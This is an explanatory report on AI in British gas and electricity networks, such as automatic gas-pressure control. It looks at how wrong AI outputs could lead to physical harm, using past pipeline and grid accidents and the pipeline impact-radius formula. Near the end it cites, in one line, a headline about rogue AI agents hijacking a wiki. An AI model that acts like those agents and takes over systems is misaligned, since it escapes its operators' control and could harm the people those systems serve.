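# Using the severity of human and environmental harm to decide which AI systems in energy need the strongest safeguards

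## Where AI is used in gas and electricity networks, and what severity means

Consequence-based classification is a way of deciding how strictly to control a piece of equipment. Engineers or regulators sort systems into classes by the harm a failure could cause, and require stronger safeguards for the higher classes, such as more testing or a second device that can stop an accident if the first one breaks. The nuclear and chemical industries have done this for decades. Energy companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in the networks that bring gas and electricity to homes. If some of these systems failed, people could die, or large amounts of methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas, could escape. Failures in other systems could do little more than inconvenience customers. People disagree about how much that difference should determine which systems get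 the strongest protection.

### How the networks work

Gas reaches a house through a series of pipes at lower and lower pressure. A pressure regulator, which British gas engineers call a governor, sits between each pressure level and the next. It is a valve that opens when the downstream pressure falls and closes when it rises, keeping that pressure near a chosen value called the set point. On a cold evening, when thousands of boilers are running, the gas loses more pressure on its way through the pipes, and the houses farthest from the regulator get the lowest pressure. The network company therefore needs a set point high enough to supply those houses when demand is highest. A higher set point than that wastes gas, because old pipes leak more as the pressure rises.

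Companies run most of the gas network with very little information. In project summaries published by their trade body, the Energy Networks Association, Britain's network companies report that technicians adjust most regulators by hand, many of them four times a year, at an average cost of £280 per regulator per year, and leave the settings high to be safe. Some districts have sensors that send pressure readings to a control room. Even so, members of the public find most gas leaks by smell, and the company often learns of low pressure when a customer's boiler stops working.

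Regulator stations usually also have a protective device, such as a valve that slams shut when the downstream pressure passes a limit. The valve responds to the pressure in the pipe and needs no instruction from the control room.

An electricity grid leaves less time for mistakes, since supply has to match demand from second to second. In Britain, the control centre of the National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances the two in real time and holds the frequency of the current at 50 hertz (Ahmadi, *Volta programme*). Sensors report the state of the lines, and staff send instructions to power stations, wind farms and batteries. Protective relays detect a fault on a line and trip a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second, before any person could react. A local fault can still spread. The fire at the North Hyde substation in west London in March 2025 shut Heathrow airport, and the UK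 government's response to *NESO's North Hyde report* cites it as an example of how quickly the effects cascade from one sector to others.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

A pressure regulator that jams open can let medium-pressure gas into pipes and appliances that can only take low pressure. Flames in boilers and cookers then grow too large, fittings leak, and houses may burn or explode, as they did in the Merrimack Valley of Massachusetts in 2018.

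Severity is how bad that harm would be if the failure happened: how many people it would kill or injure, and how much gas it would release. Likelihood is how often the failure happens. Engineers express it as a frequency per year or, for a device that only has to act in an emergency, as a probability of failure per demand. Risk combines severity and likelihood. Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, defines AI risk in the same way in the glossary of *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

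To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the regulator jams open once in 1,000 years and the shut-off valve next to it fails to close one time in 100. If the two faults are independent, the houses receive the full pressure once in 100,000 years (1,000 × 100). The valve makes the accident a hundred times rarer but no less severe when it happens. Closing the valve is a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. "Safeguard" is a broader term that also covers the alarm in the control room, the engineer who can override a bad setting and the crew that clears the street.

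Ranking by risk and ranking by severity can therefore give different results. A fault that injures one person every year and a fault that injures a hundred people once a century both average one injury a year, so they carry equal risk, but the second is far more severe.

Severity can only be judged for a specific failure, but people describe failures loosely. A wrong set point from a controller is a nuisance if the shut-off valve works, but possibly a disaster if the valve is stuck or the same software can disable it. Anyone who rates the severity of an AI failure has to say which other safeguards they assume are working.

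### What AI does in the networks in 2026

AI in British energy has moved from early pilots to increasing operational use since May 2025, according to Ofgem. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) lists forecasting and electric vehicle charging as existing uses but describes adoption as uneven.

In electricity, AI is mostly used to advise staff. Their growing workload is creating pressure to use more of it. The UK government reports that the number of balancing instructions from NESO's control room rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000. NESO's *Volta* programme includes a £1.6 million project, begun in January 2025, to develop a new real-time demand predictor for the control room. Staff who schedule generators up to a day ahead work through a largely manual 47-step analysis, and NESO is investigating whether an AI adviser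 could recommend schedules to them. According to NESO, a further project with a team from Alphabet's innovation lab aims to improve the control room's instructions to generators and batteries.

Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, gathered around 80 survey responses and held more than 40 expert interviews on AI in electricity networks. Her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) reported that grid operators around the world are interested in letting AI carry out some operations automatically within set limits, but that the practice is "neither mature nor commonplace" anywhere.

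Gas networks have gone further, at least in one task. SGN, which distributes gas to 5.8 million homes in Scotland and southern England, uses machine learning to control the set points in parts of its network. Before adding machine learning, SGN began a field trial near Southampton in early 2019 in which controllers from the technology company Utonomy, attached to existing regulators, continuously adjusted the set points, as Utility Week reported at the time. Machine learning adds predictions from two models, described in the Energy Networks Association summary of the later project. One forecasts the district's demand for gas over the next 24 hours, and the other predicts the pressure at the far ends of the network for a given demand and given set points. The software uses both to work out how low the set points can go before the farthest houses run short. An older automatic method applied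 the average pattern of the preceding days to the next one, so a sudden cold snap left the pressure too low and set off a run of alarms.

From October 2024 to March 2025, SGN and Utonomy tested the new system in five regions of southern England, using software that automatically adjusted the pressure in response to demand and weather. Average pressure at the regulators fell by up to 31%, and the companies projected that methane leakage would fall by an average of 16% where the equipment is installed, according to SGN's *Smart gas grid trial delivers significant cut in methane emissions* (2025). The pressure never dropped below the statutory minimum.

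These are good results, though the methane figure is less certain than the pressure figure. SGN's *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26* (2026) reports a pressure reduction of up to 16% over a whole year, with a proportional benefit for emissions. This suggests that SGN inferred the leakage from the pressure and did not measure it at the pipes. According to the Energy Networks Association summary, an estimate from an earlier phase of the project, based on five networks with seasonal settings, was about 7%.

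The clean safety record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Five networks for half a year make two and a half network-years. Even if each network averaged one low-pressure incident a year, a trial of that size would have about a one-in-twelve chance of recording none. And the record concerns pressure that is too low, the error to expect first from software designed to reduce pressure. Engineers can learn little from it about the jammed-open kind of accident.

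Besides the trial, SGN relies on DNV, an engineering consultancy, to independently assess the project's outputs for safety and security of supply. DNV also chairs a formal hazard study of the field trials, in which specialists review the planned operations and consider what each deviation could lead to.

SGN's policy team has since approved the first version of the product, and set points from machine learning now control pressure autonomously in the larger networks of Basingstoke and Newbury, as SGN reported in July 2026. A separate system at about 100 sites learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It has detected early signs of a failing asset about two weeks before ordinary monitoring would have, and has found a wrongly configured regulator line that could have made the network less resilient. Leaks are proving harder to detect. According to the Energy Networks Association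 summary, early in the project the team could not establish a definite link between pressure data and gas escapes.

The next step is automatic control of medium-pressure pipes. Ofgem's *Intelligent Gas Grid Project Direction Change Request* (2026) extended the project to 31 December 2026. The remaining work includes software that "autonomously optimises network pressures" around three plants that feed biomethane, a gas made from organic waste and crops, into the network. Wales & West Utilities' *Smart Pressure Control* trials have the same purpose in another part of Britain. Medium-pressure pipes feed many low-pressure districts, so a wrong pressure setting there can affect more homes.

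In May 2026 Utonomy also installed its equipment in Romania, giving the gas distributor Delgaz Grid remote control of set points on the medium-pressure network at Resita, in the west. Within a month, pressure at three far ends of the network was closely following changes at the station, according to World Pipelines' *Utonomy successfully installs medium pressure solution at Delgaz Grid*. This first phase has no AI scheduler. As of June 2026, the planned next step, about five months ahead of schedule, was to add Upredict, a machine-learning program that chooses the set points. The partners hope to extend the system to the whole region.

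In the Romanian sequence, the actuators let a remote command move the valve, whether a person or software sends it. Upredict would change who or what chooses the number in that command. Safety depends on control authority, meaning how far a system can act on physical equipment without a person or another device able to stop it. The limits and valves around the software determine that authority at least as much as the software does.

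In a 2024 assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure, the US Department of Energy considered autonomous control by AI unlikely in the near term. Yu's findings suggest that this was a fair forecast for electricity grids over the next two years. But SGN began its trial of AI control of gas pressure in October 2024. Although the department was writing about American infrastructure, the trial means that AI control of gas equipment is no longer hypothetical.

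### Five example uses

The following uses are illustrations. Each resembles something that companies run or are developing, but none describes a particular product.

- (a) An AI controller sets the gas pressure for a district of a few thousand homes. It sends new set points to the regulators through the day, and nobody approves them first. The mechanical shut-off valves stay in place, and the controller cannot operate them.
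- (b) A model ranks reported gas leaks for repair. Crews work down the list. The model touches no equipment, but a dangerous leak that it places near the bottom will wait.
- (c) An anomaly detector in an electricity control room flags unusual readings to the staff, who decide what to do. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented a near relative, an AI tool for control-room alarms.
- (d) A demand forecaster predicts how much electricity customers will use over the coming hours and the next day. Schedulers use the forecast, alongside other information, to decide which generators to have ready.
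- (e) A customer assistant answers questions about bills and accounts by text. Now and then a customer will mention a smell of gas.

These uses are not listed in ranked order, and the ones that look harmless deserve a closer look. The harm from a bad forecast depends on who or what acts on it. A scheduler who sees a forecast on a screen can treat it as advice, but SGN's controller uses the same general kind of forecast to help set the pressure, with no scheduler in between. For customer service, Ofgem's worked example deals mainly with wrong information and unfair treatment, which is reasonable for questions about bills. But if the public finds most leaks by smell, an assistant that classifies a report of a gas smell as a billing query delays the kind of message that alerts gas companies to most leaks.

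Nobody can give all five uses the same protection as a reactor shutdown system. Regulators have few inspectors, network companies have few engineers who understand both gas and machine learning, and customers pay for both through their bills. Should the uses whose failure would do the most harm get the strongest safeguards?

A customer assistant that misses one in fifty reports of gas, over millions of conversations, might hurt more people than a pressure controller that fails dangerously once in ten thousand years. The controller also reduces leakage while it runs, so delaying it for a year of extra testing would mean a year of avoidable leakage. Ofgem tells companies to match their precautions to both the likelihood and the potential impact of harm. This is sensible if someone can estimate the likelihood, but the same guidance warns that working out how uncertain an AI component is may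 be difficult and "potentially impossible".

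## How a wrong AI output leads to physical harm

An AI model takes an input, such as a pressure reading, and produces a number or a piece of text, such as a forecast. This output cannot hurt anyone by itself, but it becomes a command to a machine or advice to a person. The machine or person then changes something physical, for instance by opening a valve, or fails to make a change that was needed. Protection layers can still prevent an accident. These are safeguards that can each stop it independently of the others, so people come to harm only if every layer fails or none was installed.

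A company can break this chain at any step. It can compare a reading with other sensors, reject set points outside a fixed range, require a person's approval, or fit a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) reviewed such barriers for Norway's offshore safety authority in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*. They add that people can only count on noticing an unsafe state caused by software if they have a detector that is completely independent of that software.

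For the five example uses, the chain looks like this:

| Use | A wrong output | Who or what acts on it | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pressure controller | A set point that is too high | The pressure regulator, at once | A limit on the set point; the shut-off valve |
| (b) Leak ranking | A dangerous leak near the bottom of the list | Repair crews, who go elsewhere | A new inspection; a resident who reports the smell |
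| (c) Anomaly detector | No warning, or one that staff disbelieve | Control-room staff | Protective relays; a call from a neighbouring grid |
| (d) Demand forecaster | A forecast that is too low | Schedulers, who have too few generators ready | Reserve power; cutting off some customers |
| (e) Customer assistant | A report of a gas smell filed as a billing query | Nobody | A second call; a gas alarm in the home |

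With a wrong leak ranking, the harm comes from something that nobody does, so a shut-off valve is no help.

Four accidents between 2003 and 2024 show how the steps can go wrong. Investigators did not blame AI for any of them.

### A false reading: Merrimack Valley, 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents in the United States, reconstructed the first of these in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). The low-pressure network around Lawrence, Massachusetts, dated from the early 1900s. Fourteen regulator stations fed it, each reducing the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig) to the roughly 0.5 psig that stoves and boilers use. Each station had two pressure regulators in series, a "worker" that normally controlled the pressure and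 a "monitor" that took over if the worker failed. A small pipe called a sensing line transmitted the pressure in the main to each regulator, which opened further when the pressure in the line fell.

In 2016, Columbia Gas of Massachusetts laid a plastic main to replace an old cast-iron one, but the sensing lines at the Winthrop Avenue station stayed connected to the cast-iron main. This did no harm for almost two years because gas could flow between the two mains.

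Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September 2018, a crew following its instructions closed the valves on the bypass pipe between the mains and cut the pipe. This cut off the supply to the abandoned cast-iron main, and the pressure in it began to drop. Half a mile away, the regulators at Winthrop Avenue opened to correct the drop. The extra gas went into the plastic main and none reached the cast-iron one, so the pressure reading kept falling and the regulators kept opening. Once fully open, they let gas at 75 psig into a network meant for 0.5 psig.

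Instruments recorded the pressure rising at 3:57 p.m. The first alarm reached the company's control room in Columbus, Ohio, at 4:04. Staff there could monitor the pressure but could not change it remotely, so the controller telephoned a technician. By 4:11 the Lawrence fire department was receiving calls. At 4:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard a large flow of gas through the regulators and shut them off. Almost 50 minutes later, a gauge at a house near the work site still showed 2.5 pounds per square inch, about five times the normal pressure.

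One house exploded and its chimney fell onto a car, killing an 18-year-old. Twenty-two people went to hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, and the authorities asked more than 50,000 people to leave their homes.

The backup regulator (the monitor) did not help because it took its readings from the same abandoned main as the primary regulator (the worker). Both received the same false readings, so both opened. The NTSB tested both regulators afterwards and found no deficiencies. The monitor was there in case the worker jammed, which did not happen. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. A backup makes accidents much rarer only if its faults are independent of the first device's, and at Winthrop Avenue any false reading that affected the worker was certain to affect the monitor. The houses also lacked the individual regulators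 that houses on high-pressure networks have.

The station complied with the federal rules, which required that no single incident "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle" could disable both devices. The danger of isolating a main with its sensing lines still attached was well known. In 1977, a gas company in El Paso, Texas, did this with a cast-iron main and overpressurised more than 750 customers' service lines. Columbia Gas's parent company had warned in 2015 that a regulator cut off from its sensing line would open and might cause "a catastrophic event". It told staff to consult the regulator specialists before digging within 25 feet of a station, but the crew in Lawrence was working more than 2,000 feet away. Several people on the project knew that someone had to move the sensing lines, but nobody wrote it into the plan.

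No AI was involved. The pressure regulators followed a fixed rule that works well as long as the sensing line measures the pipe that the station supplies. But an AI controller given the same false reading could make the same mistake. Suppose a model operates the valve directly and has learned from years of records in which falling pressure means that customers are using more gas, and opening the valve restores the pressure. None of the records cover an abandoned main. The model would open the valve, get an even lower reading and open it further.

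The controller in example use (a) has less control authority because it only changes the set point, and the regulator still measures the pressure. A false low reading from a sensor at the far end of the district would make the controller raise the set point to the limit the engineers had fixed. That limit has to be tight because even a small rise in pressure can be destructive. In East Boston in 1983, flooding held a regulator open and the pressure rose from about 0.25 psig to more than 0.6 psig, enough to destroy a restaurant and two homes. The shut-off valve behind the controller also has to measure the pressure in the live main, because it would stay open too if its sensing line ran to the abandoned pipe.

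Good software might have done better than the pressure regulators. Sensors at two other places in the network showed the pressure rising while the sensing lines at Winthrop Avenue showed it falling. A program that compared them could have flagged the contradiction, much as SGN's monitoring found a wrongly configured regulator line. But the program would also have needed a way to close a valve, because the staff in Columbus had correct readings and could only make telephone calls.

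### An alarm that people misread: Marshall, 2010

Where AI only advises, people can still cause an accident by responding wrongly to a correct output. The Canadian company Enbridge ran Line 6B, an oil pipeline across Michigan, from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during a planned shutdown, the pipe split in a wetland near Marshall. Alarms appeared on the operator's screen within seconds. Within five minutes, software that compares the oil entering the pipe with the oil leaving it had raised a severe leak alarm.

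The staff attributed the alarms to column separation, a vapour bubble in a partly filled pipe, according to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). The leak alarm cleared by itself when the oil stopped flowing, and the operators stopped worrying about it. The next morning they started the line twice and pumped for about an hour and a half. During the first start, they pumped in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only about 71,000 gallons in total had come out at the far end by the time they stopped. The operator said that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". An analyst told the shift lead that the leak alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable when the pipe contained vapour.

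Enbridge learned of the rupture after 17 hours, when a gas company employee called to report oil in a creek. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

The staff had some reason to doubt the alarms. Line 6B had experienced three column separations in the previous 12 months, and Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, told Inside Climate News that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false (*Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice— During 2010 Michigan Oil Spill*).

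Enbridge required operators to stop pumping if they could not clear a column separation within ten minutes. The company adopted this rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when controllers misread the alarms in the same way and pumped for more than an hour, according to an NTSB account quoted in The Tyee (2012). In 2010, a shift lead turned instead to a draft procedure that allowed more time.

Catching real faults is therefore not enough for an anomaly detector like example use (c). Enbridge's software detected the leak, but the staff were not persuaded. An AI detector with far fewer false alarms might have persuaded them, which is an argument for using one. Otherwise, the protection has to come from a rule that requires stopping the pumps while people are still arguing about the cause.

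### A warning system that fails silently: the 2003 blackout

A control room can also lose its alarms without anyone noticing. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled while processing an event. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the system could not alert operators to a failure of its alarms. The rest of the system kept collecting valid data, but the operators took the empty alarm list to mean that conditions were normal.

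When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup server, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later, in another common-cause failure. The system had paged the company's computer engineers, who restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the engineers did not check this with the control room.

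Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Staff at neighbouring companies telephoned about tripped lines, but the FirstEnergy operators discounted the calls because they conflicted with their screens. Soon after 16:00 the failure spread through parts of eight states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some places in the United States had no power for four days.

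The software fault, which lay somewhere in four million lines of code (The Register, *Tracking the Blackout bug*, 2004), did not cause all this on its own. The task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor communication, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), then the industry's reliability body, went further in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and traced the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. Both conclusions seem fair, but working alarms would have given the operators about an hour to respond after the first line failed.

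A silent failure is especially easy to miss in an AI anomaly detector, because a working detector is also silent most of the time. Staff can only tell whether the detector is working if something tests it, for example by feeding it a known fault every few minutes.

### A dangerous leak low on the list: Jackson, 2024

Surveyors for the gas distributor Atmos Energy found two underground leaks in Jackson, Mississippi, in November and December 2023 and classified both as nonhazardous. The company scheduled the second for repair within three years, as DeSoto County News reported in *NTSB: Expansive clay pulled gas lines loose before Mississippi explosions*. On 24 January 2024, gas from the first leak blew up a house and killed Clara Barbour, 82. Three days later, gas from the second destroyed two more houses less than a mile away.

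The classification may have been right when the surveyors made it. According to the NTSB's *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Home Explosions and Fires* (2026), the clay soil shifted and gradually pulled the pipes out of their couplings, and the leaks became hazardous before Atmos repaired them. The company had no general procedure requiring staff to recheck open leaks frequently in such soil. The NTSB also found that gaps in the records of its service pipes kept Atmos from assessing the risk effectively.

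A model that ranks leaks, like example use (b), would have the same difficulty. A score describes a leak as it was when last measured. The lowest-ranked leaks wait longest for a crew, so they have the most time to get worse.

A formula can misrank a defect, just as a surveyor can. An inspection tool found the crack in Line 6B five years before the pipe split there. Enbridge calculated the pressure at which each cracked section would fail and dug up the sections where that pressure was below a threshold. It treated the tool's crack depth measurement as exact, despite a stated tolerance of 0.02 inch, and it used a wall thickness of 0.285 inch for a pipe with a nominal thickness of 0.25 inch. When the NTSB redid the calculation, it found that changing either assumption was enough to put the crack on the excavation list.

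### What AI adds

Ordinary equipment and software caused all four accidents, so these failures can happen without AI. But AI makes some of them more likely or harder to notice.

A machine-learning model fits a relationship between inputs and outputs in past data. If an input is unlike anything in those data, the model still returns an output that looks no different from a good one. Some models also output a confidence score, but it comes from the same training and can be high when the answer is wrong. Markussen and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar situation may not trigger an alarm. The barriers then take effect only if somebody works out from other information that something is wrong.

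Models can also become less accurate even if nobody changes them. *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, an interview published by Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety authority, describes how this happens when conditions drift away from the data a model was trained on. In a gas network, it could happen as households replace boilers with heat pumps. The model would keep predicting the old demand on cold evenings and hold the pressure higher than the remaining customers need. Small daily errors like these are hard for people to spot, and they matter most where the system already runs close to its limits.

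Copies of one model share its faults. Suppose a gas company has 200 districts, each with a mechanical regulator that fails dangerously once in 1,000 years on average. If the faults are independent, the company should expect one such failure every five years and almost never two on the same day. If a single model sets the pressure in all 200 districts, an error that only appears in extreme cold can appear in every district on the same night. Emergency services would struggle to cope, given that a fault at one station in the Merrimack Valley used up the mutual aid available to three fire departments within half an hour.

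Attackers can cause these failures deliberately. They might alter the model or its commands, or they could falsify its inputs. The regulators at Winthrop Avenue opened fully because of a false low-pressure reading, and an attacker who could fake that reading might get the same response from an AI controller. Older regulators can be physically tampered with too, but someone has to go to each station, whereas a networked controller may let one person reach many stations.

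Companies usually address these problems by having a person watch the system, and Havtil found that many rely on this too heavily. Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer at Havtil, cites research showing that people lose track of what an automated system is doing and become less able to intervene over time. They also tend to trust its decisions too much. An operator who looks at the same data as the model is not an independent protection layer, because a bad sensor can cause both to make mistakes. Markussen and colleagues argue that deep knowledge of the physical process will usually help an operator more than knowledge of how the AI works. For example, the operator in Marshall who wondered where the oil had gone was reasoning about what was physically happening in the pipe.

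### Recorded AI accidents in energy

News reports up to November 2026 seem to describe no gas or electricity accident that investigators have attributed to AI, although specialised AI incident databases may include cases the press missed. Havtil said in 2025 that it had received no reports of AI incidents in Norway's offshore petroleum industry and that nobody had investigated one.

*The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, said he believed "super intelligence" was behind a wave of outages at banks, airlines and Microsoft, though these were not energy accidents. The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted that an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl was only a matter of time, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a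 Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026). Shortly before, human saboteurs had attacked German power infrastructure using fairly primitive methods, as *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (Machine, 2026) describes.

The lack of recorded accidents is mildly reassuring at best. AI control of gas pressure is still rare, so it has had little opportunity to go wrong. Companies may also have had AI-related incidents without recording them as AI-related. Havtil noted that nobody had yet developed criteria for reporting such incidents. Investigators who follow NERC's approach would look beyond a faulty model to the managers who installed it, and might not list AI among the causes. AI's role is even harder to trace when it only gives advice. If a model gives a leak a low score and a supervisor postpones the repair until spring, the records may show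 only the supervisor's decision.

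## Estimating how much harm a failure would do

Engineers can estimate the severity of many accidents before they happen. For a gas release, they work out how much gas would escape, whether it would burn at the break or drift before igniting, how many people would be close enough to be harmed, and how long the gas would flow before somebody stopped it.

Whether gas from a broken pipeline burns or drifts depends on the type of gas. Natural gas is lighter than air, so it rises and rarely forms a burnable cloud near the ground, and most of the danger comes from the heat of a fire at the break. Carbon dioxide does not burn, but it can spread along the ground without any smell. When a carbon dioxide pipeline ruptured in Satartia, Mississippi, in 2020, 45 people went to hospital, according to the US Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis of the PIPELINE Safety Act of 2025* (2026).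 *Derivation of Potential Impact Radius Formulae for Vapor Cloud Dispersion* (2005), which the US government commissioned from Michael Baker Jr., Inc., gives separate formulas for gases that drift, because a formula for fires does not apply to them.

### The impact radius of a gas pipeline

For gas transmission pipelines, the large high-pressure lines that supply local networks, US federal rules reduce the whole estimate to one formula (49 CFR 192.903):

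r = 0.69 × √(p × d²)

Here r is the potential impact radius in feet, p is the line's maximum allowed pressure in pounds per square inch (psi), and d is its diameter in inches. Doubling the diameter doubles the radius, while doubling the pressure increases it by about 41%.

The formula comes from *A Model for Sizing High Consequence Areas Associated with Natural Gas Pipelines* (Stephens, 2000), a study for the gas industry's research institute. Stephens assumed that a pipe breaks all the way across and that gas pours out of both ends and ignites almost at once. The flow depends on the pressure and the area of the hole, which is why the formula contains p × d². Because the flow drops to a fraction of its peak within seconds, he replaced it with a steady flow at a third of the peak. He treated the fire as a single point of heat at ground level. The heat that reaches a person falls with the square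 of the distance, so solving for the distance gives the formula its square root.

Stephens also set the threshold for dangerous heat at 5,000 British thermal units (Btu) per square foot per hour. He assumed that a person outdoors would take up to five seconds to react, then run at 5 miles an hour and reach shelter about 200 feet away within 30 seconds of the start. At the threshold, about one in 100 people exposed for that long would die, and a wooden house would take about 20 minutes to catch fire, even with a flame nearby. People caught outdoors beyond the circle could therefore still die, but on these assumptions fewer than one in 100 would.

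NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011) describes a pipeline rupture in a residential area of San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010. The line was 30 inches in diameter, and the company gave its maximum allowable pressure as 400 psi. Multiplying the pressure by the square of the diameter gives 360,000. The square root of that is 600, and multiplying it by 0.69 gives a potential impact radius of 414 feet.

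NTSB investigators reported that the fire killed eight people, destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. They found damaged homes up to 600 feet from the break. A circle with that radius has about twice the area of the one the formula gives.

San Bruno was not an exception. NTSB's *Enbridge Inc. Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2022), on a 2019 accident near Danville, Kentucky, compared the formula with what investigators had found at four ruptures:

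| Rupture | Calculated radius | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsbad, New Mexico, 2000 | 598 feet | 12 campers killed about 675 feet away |
| San Bruno, California, 2010 | 414 feet | Homes damaged up to 600 feet away |
| Sissonville, West Virginia, 2012 | 567 feet | Heat damage up to 610 feet away |
| Danville, Kentucky, 2019 | 633 feet | One person killed 640 feet away; homes damaged up to 1,100 feet away |

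The NTSB traced the shortfall to several of Stephens's assumptions. In all four accidents, the explosion threw out a section of pipe, so the gas escaped faster than his flow equation predicts. He also assumed a steady flow, which resembles the middle or end of a release, but the worst injuries usually happen at the beginning. At Danville, the flame leaned east instead of rising straight up, and the heat reached farther on that side.

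The assumptions about people were optimistic too. The Danville pipe broke at 1:23 a.m., when most people would have been asleep. A sheriff's deputy rescued an elderly couple with limited mobility 480 feet from the break. Neither could have run 200 feet in 25 seconds. The NTSB cited an engineering firm's finding that, under the formula's assumptions, more than half of people aged 60 to 80 would probably die.

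A petroleum industry standard recommends a heat limit of 1,500 Btu per square foot per hour where workers in suitable clothing may have to stay for two or three minutes. Using that figure instead of 5,000 in Stephens's equation would increase the San Bruno radius from 414 feet to about 750.

Stephens had checked the formula against 12 earlier ruptures in the United States and Canada and thought it somewhat cautious. In all but one, the fire spread no farther from the pipeline, measured at right angles to it, than the formula predicted. Measuring this way makes sense for drawing a corridor along a pipeline that might break anywhere, but it understates how far the fire from one break can reach. In Edison, New Jersey, in 1994, the fire reached 720 feet to the side of the pipeline, within the predicted 770 or so, but 960 feet from the break itself. Stephens also warned that most of the accidents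 occurred in thinly populated places, so the distances to the injured mainly showed where people happened to be.

The formula is still useful for ranking pipelines, since a line with twice the radius threatens a much larger area, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular house is safe.

It also has no term for how long the gas flows. At San Bruno, gas flowed for about an hour and a half before the company closed valves on both sides of the break, according to the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline regulator. At Danville, it took 56 minutes to close both valves. The station operator saw the fire but waited for instructions, and closed the first valve about 16 minutes after the rupture, although it takes less than four minutes to operate. Another employee had to travel to the second valve.

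NTSB's *Potential Impact Radius* (2022) divides the harm into phases. The blast and fireball come at ignition, and then the fire persists and spreads until someone isolates the pipe. Faster valves can shorten the second phase but do almost nothing for people caught in the first. In 2026 PHMSA proposed giving companies 90 days, up from 14, to make such valves operational.

### High consequence areas

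The radius determines which stretches of pipeline get extra protection. A stretch is a high consequence area if a circle of that radius, centered on the pipe, contains at least 20 buildings meant for people to occupy or a site that is hard to evacuate, such as a hospital. Under an alternative method in the Code of Federal Regulations' *What definitions apply to this subpart?*, all of the more densely populated locations (Classes 3 and 4) count, and the company uses circles only for the rest of the pipeline.

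In high consequence areas, the company must run a programme to assess the pipe, identify threats to it and reduce the risks, according to *Gas Pipeline Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. PHMSA's *Current Implementation of Gas PIR* reports that in the most thinly populated class of location, only 1,646 of 236,538 miles of pipeline were in high consequence areas in October 2022.

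The Advocate-Messenger's *NTSB releases 2019 Lincoln County gas pipeline explosion summary report* noted that the pipe at Danville broke outside any such area, so the law did not require Enbridge to assess the risk there, though it did so voluntarily. Since July 2020 the rules have also recognised moderate consequence areas, where the circle contains at least five occupied buildings or part of a major road. Companies must reassess some of the pipelines in these areas every ten years. The step between classes is still abrupt, and an error of a few dozen feet in the radius can determine whether the circle includes the twentieth house.

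A high classification protects people only if the extra work it requires is done well. The pipe segment that broke at San Bruno was in a high consequence area, according to a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) document, and had been classified correctly. But the company's inspection programme failed to find the defective pipe, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named that failure as part of the probable cause.

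The definition of a high consequence area for gas pipelines also leaves out most environmental harm. For pipelines that carry oil and other liquids, these areas include drinking water sources and the habitats of endangered species, according to PHMSA's *Fact Sheet*. The gas definition in RSPA's *Pipeline Safety* (2002), a rule from PHMSA's predecessor, concerns harm to people and their property. A rupture in an empty field can release as much methane as one in a suburb, but that does not make the field a high consequence area.

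The NTSB recommended in 2022 that PHMSA revise the formula. PHMSA was considering changes, but the GAO found in 2024 that the agency lacked the accident data to tell how accurate the formula was. PHMSA was still working on the problem in September 2025. The Senate's pipeline safety bill would require a review of the method and make accident investigators record any damage outside the calculated radius. A House committee approved its own bill in July 2026, allowing the two chambers to begin negotiations (Picon, 2026, *Committee approves bipartisan pipeline safety bill*).

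### A six-foot radius and fires in three towns

A more basic problem, which better data would not fix, is that the formula can understate the harm a failure would do. In the Merrimack Valley in 2018, overpressure in a local low-pressure network started fires in three towns. For an illustrative 12-inch main in such a network, running at 0.5 psi, the formula gives a radius of 0.69 × √(0.5 × 144), or about 6 feet, so the main would seem to need hardly any protection.

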